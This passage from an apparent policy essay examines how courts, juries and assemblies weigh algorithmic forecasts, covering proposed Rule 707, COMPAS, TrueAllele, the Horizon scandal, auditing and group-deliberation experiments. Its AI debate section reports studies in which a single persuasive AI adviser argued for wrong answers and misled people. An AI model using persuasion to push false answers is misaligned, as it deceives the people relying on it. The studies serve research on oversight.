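The draft is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. A judge should usually exclude their output, unless an expert describes how the developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs. If the aim is accuracy, this ranks explanation and testing in the wrong order, since good test results are better evidence of accuracy than a good explanation. The drafters may have been thinking of the opposing lawyer, who can use an explanation to look for cases that the tests missed.

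The notes also suggest a jury instruction. The November 2025 version would tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "or unreliable" simply because a machine produced it. The May 2026 version leaves out "or unreliable". The earlier wording seems better, because people often give good machine advice too little weight, and a one-sided warning could make that worse.

### A rule that stalled

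On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend Rule 707 for now. The new text would need another round of public comment, and the members wanted technical experts to examine it first. They were also studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). The committee's report to its parent body's meeting on 3 and 4 June listed the rule only for information. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

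According to LexVisio (2026), the committee scheduled its conference with experts and lawyers for 15 October to consider whether the country needed such a rule and how to write it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and how to define AI.

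Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, and Bellin would extend this to what an AI system told them. Furman's report says the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. That objection isn't decisive, because although courts exclude hearsay largely because the speaker isn't there to answer questions, they make exceptions when there are other grounds for trusting the statement. Independent tests could provide such grounds for an AI system.

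### Who gets to read the code?

Rule 702 leaves open how much of a program the other side may see. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had considered a COMPAS risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the answers that went into the score and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court required future reports to warn, among other things, that the formula was secret and that nobody had yet validated the score on people in Wisconsin.

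A judge can learn from those warnings to be careful, but not how careful to be. A validation study would have been more useful to both Loomis and the judge, and the company could have allowed one without publishing its formula.

A New Jersey appeal court went further in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Its developer objected that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines of code, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years. The court still required the prosecution to let the defence's experts examine the code, under an order protecting the company's secrets.

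Reading code can reveal faults that ordinary testing misses. When a defence expert examined a different DNA program that New York City's laboratory had used, he found that it sometimes dropped data from its calculations. The laboratory had not disclosed this. Reading a language model's code would reveal much less, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers. An expert could learn more by running the model on hundreds of altered versions of the same case.

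### The Post Office and its computer

The Horizon accounting system made no forecasts, but it is a clear example of what can happen when nobody checks a machine for the court. The British Post Office introduced it in 1999 with software from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the person who ran the branch. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. In 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

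English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that computers work unless there is evidence that they don't. Defendants could in theory rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that contained evidence of faults. In 2019 a High Court judge examined the Post Office's Horizon system at length and found that the early version was "not remotely robust".

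Even a system that hardly ever fails can be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose that, out of 10,000 branches, ten managers steal money and Horizon wrongly reports a loss at one branch in every 500. The system is right about 99.8% of the honest branches, but it produces 20 false reports alongside ten true ones. Without other evidence, a jury should assume a one in three chance that a manager with a reported loss is a thief. The presumption that the computer works leads the jury to ignore the 20 false reports.

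Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. Anyone writing a replacement would face the problem that troubled the drafters of Rule 707, which is how to require proof for complicated systems without also requiring it for every text message and breath test.

### Checks before a forecast reaches the body

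The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers before anyone challenges a system in court. It classes as high-risk some systems that help police assess whether a person will offend, and some that help judges research facts and law. Developers of such systems must use suitable data, keep records, state how accurate the system is and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

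For most of the uses on the list, the developer assesses its own compliance. The Act would probably not cover an ordinary simulation made for a citizens' assembly. An assembly therefore needs its own checker, and it matters who pays the checker.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, auditors were assigned to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

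The researchers made these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. An assembly's organisers could copy all of them at modest cost by choosing the checker at random from a list of qualified people, paying a fixed fee from the assembly's own budget and having a second person redo part of the work.

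## Does group discussion help, and which forms of dissent improve the result?

Discussion alone does little to help a group use a forecast well. In most experiments so far, people who discussed a question were no more accurate than people who answered alone, although they sometimes felt more confident. The easiest safeguard is to have members write down their own estimates before they see the forecast or talk to each other. There is some evidence that debates between AI systems help, less that devil's advocates do, and hardly any that minority reports do.

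### Pairs that ignore advice and groups that follow it

Minson and Mueller (2012), in *The Cost of Collaboration*, had people make numerical estimates alone or in pairs and then showed them other people's estimates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, 252 people took part. Individuals gave the outside estimates a weight of about 0.32, and pairs about 0.20. Pairs gave them less weight because they were more confident in their own estimates, but they were no better at judging whose estimate was closer. They would have been significantly more accurate if they had weighted the outside estimates as much as individuals did.

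Critics objected that pairs *should* give advice less weight. If a pair's estimate already combines two opinions, one outsider's estimate deserves a third of the weight, compared with half when the outsider advises one person. By that standard, the pairs discounted advice no more than the individuals did. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the two opinions in a pair were not independent, because the partners had talked without first committing to separate estimates. The pairs' joint estimates missed by 40.4 percentage points on average, compared with 34.4 for a plain average of two people's separate estimates, so the pairs had lost information in discussion that averaging would have kept.

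Groups can also rely on advice too much. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 326 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. They worked alone or in chatroom groups of two or three that had to agree on an answer, and they saw a yes-or-no prediction based on the COMPAS risk score.

| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
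| Followed the machine when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the machine when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Gave the right answer | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the machine more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the small difference in accuracy between them could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right on 56.7% of the cases in the pool the researchers sampled from. Groups did have the advantage that their accuracy differed less by defendants' race. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was under 2 points.

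One likely reason for the opposite results is when people saw the advice. Minson and Mueller's pairs agreed on a number before they saw any, while the chatroom participants saw the COMPAS prediction before they started talking. Perhaps discussion makes people more confident in whatever they start from. But the experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether the advice came from people or a machine, and no experiment seems to have varied only the order.

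### How talk loses information

Early speakers can have far too much influence, even if everyone is sensible. Suppose twelve jurors each have a private impression that is right 60% of the time, and they speak in turn. If the first two agree, a third juror with the opposite impression should side with them, because two impressions outweigh one. Every later juror is in the same position, so the vote can end 12 to 0 based on only two impressions. When the first two agree, they are wrong about 31% of the time (0.16 / 0.52).

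If jurors first hear the forecast of a machine that is right 90% of the time, no single juror's impression is strong enough to justify contradicting it. The jury then never finds out whether nine of the twelve would have disagreed, which would have been enough to overrule the machine. Some of the chatroom groups began this way, with a first message such as "I agree with the machine prediction."

Groups also tend to neglect facts that only one member knows. If each of twelve members has a 20% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know has a 93% chance of coming up, compared with 20% for a fact only one of them knows. Yet facts known to only one member are often more useful, because they may be missing from the forecast. An assembly member who installs heat pumps, for example, might be the only one who knows that local firms have no spare staff.

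A group can also hand responsibility to the machine. In Chiang and colleagues' study, some group members settled disagreements by saying "let's just go with the machine." After correct decisions, group members gave the machine more of the credit than people deciding alone did. They did not give it detectably more of the blame after wrong decisions, so the evidence that groups use a machine as an excuse is incomplete.

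Better evidence comes from professionals. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to judges, because they can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. Jurors don't have careers to protect in the same way, but they may also be relieved to have a recommendation to point to.

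### Writing estimates down first

When members write down their estimates privately before discussion, the first speaker cannot influence those estimates, and the chair can see whether anyone disagrees. If eleven jurors write 15% and one writes 2%, the chair can ask the dissenter to speak first, and may learn that the man being assessed is bedridden.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether group discussion improves people's individual answers. Participants read two AI systems' arguments about a scientific or technical question, chose an answer, and then discussed the question in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

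The researchers also calculated how accurate groups would have been if they had voted without talking. A majority vote would have been right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains, but this is partly because the voting groups started from a lower level. The final figures are so close that it is more sensible to conclude only that a short discussion helped little on these questions, where members had little private knowledge to share.

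This method can also fail because people who have committed to a number may defend it, and individuals already tend to give good machine advice too little weight. Anonymous estimates should help, since members can change them without losing face. The chair could collect a second set of estimates after the discussion and show members how far the group moved towards the forecast.

### Devil's advocates

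A chair can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, cite evidence that this makes groups re-examine their reasons and can improve their decisions. But they also cite findings by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and others that dissent is most powerful when the dissenter believes it, and that people playing a role find sincere dissent hard to imitate. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that the advocate risks losing the group's acceptance.

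If people are more likely to object when the majority is wrong, a sincere objection is some evidence against the majority, which is a good reason to take it more seriously than an appointed advocate's. The advocate would object either way, so the objection itself is no more informative than the agreement of Goldman's blind follower, and only the arguments count. A chair can't appoint a sincere dissenter but may find one already in the group by collecting private estimates.

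A language model can play devil's advocate without risking social standing. Chiang and colleagues tested this with 350 people in 120 groups, who again predicted reoffending with a machine's help. This time, everyone made a private prediction before seeing the machine's. The devil's advocate argued against either the machine's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

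Of the four versions of the advocate tested, only the one that opposed the machine and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was small, at 0.135 on the study's standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). Because the study tested four versions, this result could easily be luck.

The gain also came mostly outside the cases in which groups most needed a critic. The researchers had trained the machine on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. The advocate, which had no information about what was missing from the training data, did not reliably help groups with these defendants. The groups with this advocate also rated their own performance lowest, perhaps because constant argument is unpleasant.

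The advocate ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A current model would argue better, but that could make decisions worse, because an advocate that always opposes a machine that is right 90% of the time will argue for the wrong answer in nine cases out of ten. The advocate would probably be more useful if it were given the forecaster's test results and asked how the present case differs from the tested ones.

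### A second forecaster

A second forecast, from people who built their model separately, gives a group something that an advocate can't, which is new evidence. Suppose two unbiased simulations each have a typical error of 10 percentage points, and an assembly averages their forecasts. If r is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is:

10 × √((1 + r) / 2)

If two forecasts each have a typical error of 10 points, their average has a typical error of 7.1 points when their errors are unrelated, 8.7 when the correlation between the errors is 0.5, and 9.7 when it is 0.9. A second forecast therefore adds little if it shares its data or its language model with the first.

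The assembly can also learn from the gap between the forecasts. If their errors are unrelated, two such simulations should typically differ by about 14 points. If one predicts that 60% of households will accept a grant and the other predicts 15%, at least one is probably less accurate than its makers think, and the assembly should ask both teams which assumption accounts for the difference. A small gap doesn't guarantee that either is accurate, since the models may share a mistake.

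Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI models discuss the same questions and found some support for using different systems. In panels that mixed several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

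There is little direct evidence on how a second forecast affects lay bodies. Texas jurors gave lower risk ratings when the defence called an expert, though the defendants in those cases may have been less dangerous. A second forecast can do harm if members treat any disagreement as proof that no forecast can be trusted, or if one side orders several forecasts and shows only the one it likes. The body should choose the second forecaster itself and agree, before seeing the result, to publish it.

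### Two AI systems before a lay judge

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories that only the AI systems could read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about Covid-19 and recruited both people who accepted the mainstream science and people who doubted it. The table adds the individual results from Carro and colleagues. All the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

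| Experiment | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (60% right with no help) | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | From 61% to 60% | From 63% to 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | From 51% to 49% | From 41% to 58% |

Debate did better each time, but the conditions in the first experiment were unusually favourable because the AI systems could quote from the story and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The later experiments are closer to what an assembly would face, and their results are weaker. In the most recent one, only about 90 people judged a debate alone, so 58% is not clearly better than guessing.

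Rahman and colleagues also measured how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after a debate but 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

When a single persuasive adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% of them still had the right answer afterwards. Khan and colleagues found that AI models acting as judges became less accurate when a single adviser was made more persuasive, but more accurate when both sides in a debate were. These experiments exaggerate the danger of a real forecaster, which should be wrong much less than half the time. Even so, an assembly that plans to question one AI forecaster at length would be safer with a second system arguing against it.

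None of these experiments involved forecasts, which are much harder to check than a quotation from a story. Giving both sides equal time might pull jurors' estimates towards 50% when the evidence supports 15%. The systems could instead debate points that members can check, such as whether the modellers used the right comparison group, and members could use the forecast's track record to decide how much weight to give it.

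### Unanimity and minority reports

A unanimity rule gives every member a veto, so the majority has to answer a lone dissenter, but it also gives the majority a reason to pressure the dissenter to give in. Carro and colleagues tested this only on AI models. In panels of three copies of one model, the copy in the minority gave up its answer 25% of the time when the panel could disagree and 54% of the time when it had to agree. When agreement was required, discussion reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. People may behave differently, but the chatroom groups that let the machine break ties were also required to agree.

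Unanimity also changes whose values decide the case, because it raises the threshold for confinement to that of the most reluctant juror. Suppose twelve jurors all accept a 15% forecast, and each will vote to confine the man only if they think 15% counts as "likely". About 82% of the Texas jurors surveyed thought it did. If the twelve were a random sample of such jurors and nobody gave way, all of them would vote to confine him in only about 9% of juries (0.817¹²), whereas a simple majority would do so almost every time. The higher threshold protects the man from needless confinement, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate of his risk more accurate.

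An advisory body can let its members disagree in writing. In South Australia, the third of the jury that supported the nuclear waste project under certain conditions could record its view, so the government learned more than it would have from a forced consensus. A minority report is most useful if it explains whether the minority rejects the forecast or accepts it but uses a different threshold, because new evidence could settle only the disagreement about the forecast.

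No experiment seems to have tested whether minority reports improve decisions. They could fail because the majority can let dissenters write their own chapter instead of answering them. To prevent this, the organisers could require the majority to reply to every factual objection before the final vote.

### When professionals overrule the score

Dissenters matter only if the group is free to depart from the forecast. The best field evidence on this freedom comes from professionals who decide many cases, so it is weaker evidence about lay people.

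There is some encouraging evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault sometimes caused the system to show them the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

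The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. They had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves and had learned to do the job before the score existed. Any of these advantages could have led them to the right decision, and a jury that sees only a score and a short summary has none of them. The workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, except among the very highest.

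*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases handled by child protection teams of about five people in Colorado. The teams could consult a risk score in only some of the cases. Children in those cases had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The trial had no algorithm-only group to confirm this.

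The teams' notes suggest that the score helped by summarising the family's history, so members spent more of the discussion on matters it left out, such as who now lived in the home and what had recently changed. Groups usually do almost the reverse, neglecting facts that only one member knows. The trial can't show how much the discussion contributed, because no worker decided a case alone.

The discouraging evidence comes from bail judges in a large American city, who could overrule an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look less accurate just for being more lenient. They used differences between judges who had received similar cases to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

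When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked the cases at random. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

Other research is less favourable to algorithms. Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports a randomised trial in which a risk score's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of risk scores in criminal justice, finds that these scores have had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions. Results from one city are not enough to conclude that judges should always follow the algorithm.

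### Good and bad reasons to override

Angelova and colleagues found that the good and bad judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and the worse ones to demographics such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on bail.

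A jury can apply the same distinction. The bedridden man's stroke is a good reason to depart from his score, but a murder that another released man committed last month is not, however much the jurors have read about it. A juror's feeling that a man "seems dangerous" could reflect something real, but the bail study suggests that it usually doesn't.

Banning overrides would prevent good ones as well as bad ones. Writing down the reason for a large adjustment takes only a few minutes, and requiring it gives the other members something to check.

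A standing body, such as a parole board, can go further by recording each forecast, each override and the reason for it, and what happened next. If its overrides are right 65% of the time, it would need about 45 with known outcomes before that rate was two standard errors above 50%. It could then sort its overrides by reason and stop accepting the reasons that usually turn out wrong. But it would learn mainly from people it released against the machine's advice.

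Publicity is a poor substitute for such records. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. The judges had responded to the risk of blame, but the rate of misconduct hardly changed, so their decisions had not become more accurate.

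A jury breaks up after one case and usually never learns how its decision turned out. The court could collect jurors' anonymous estimates before and after they hear the score, along with their reasons for departing from it. Researchers could then compare these with the outcomes for released men across many trials, and judges could warn later juries about the reasons that had most often led earlier juries to make mistakes.
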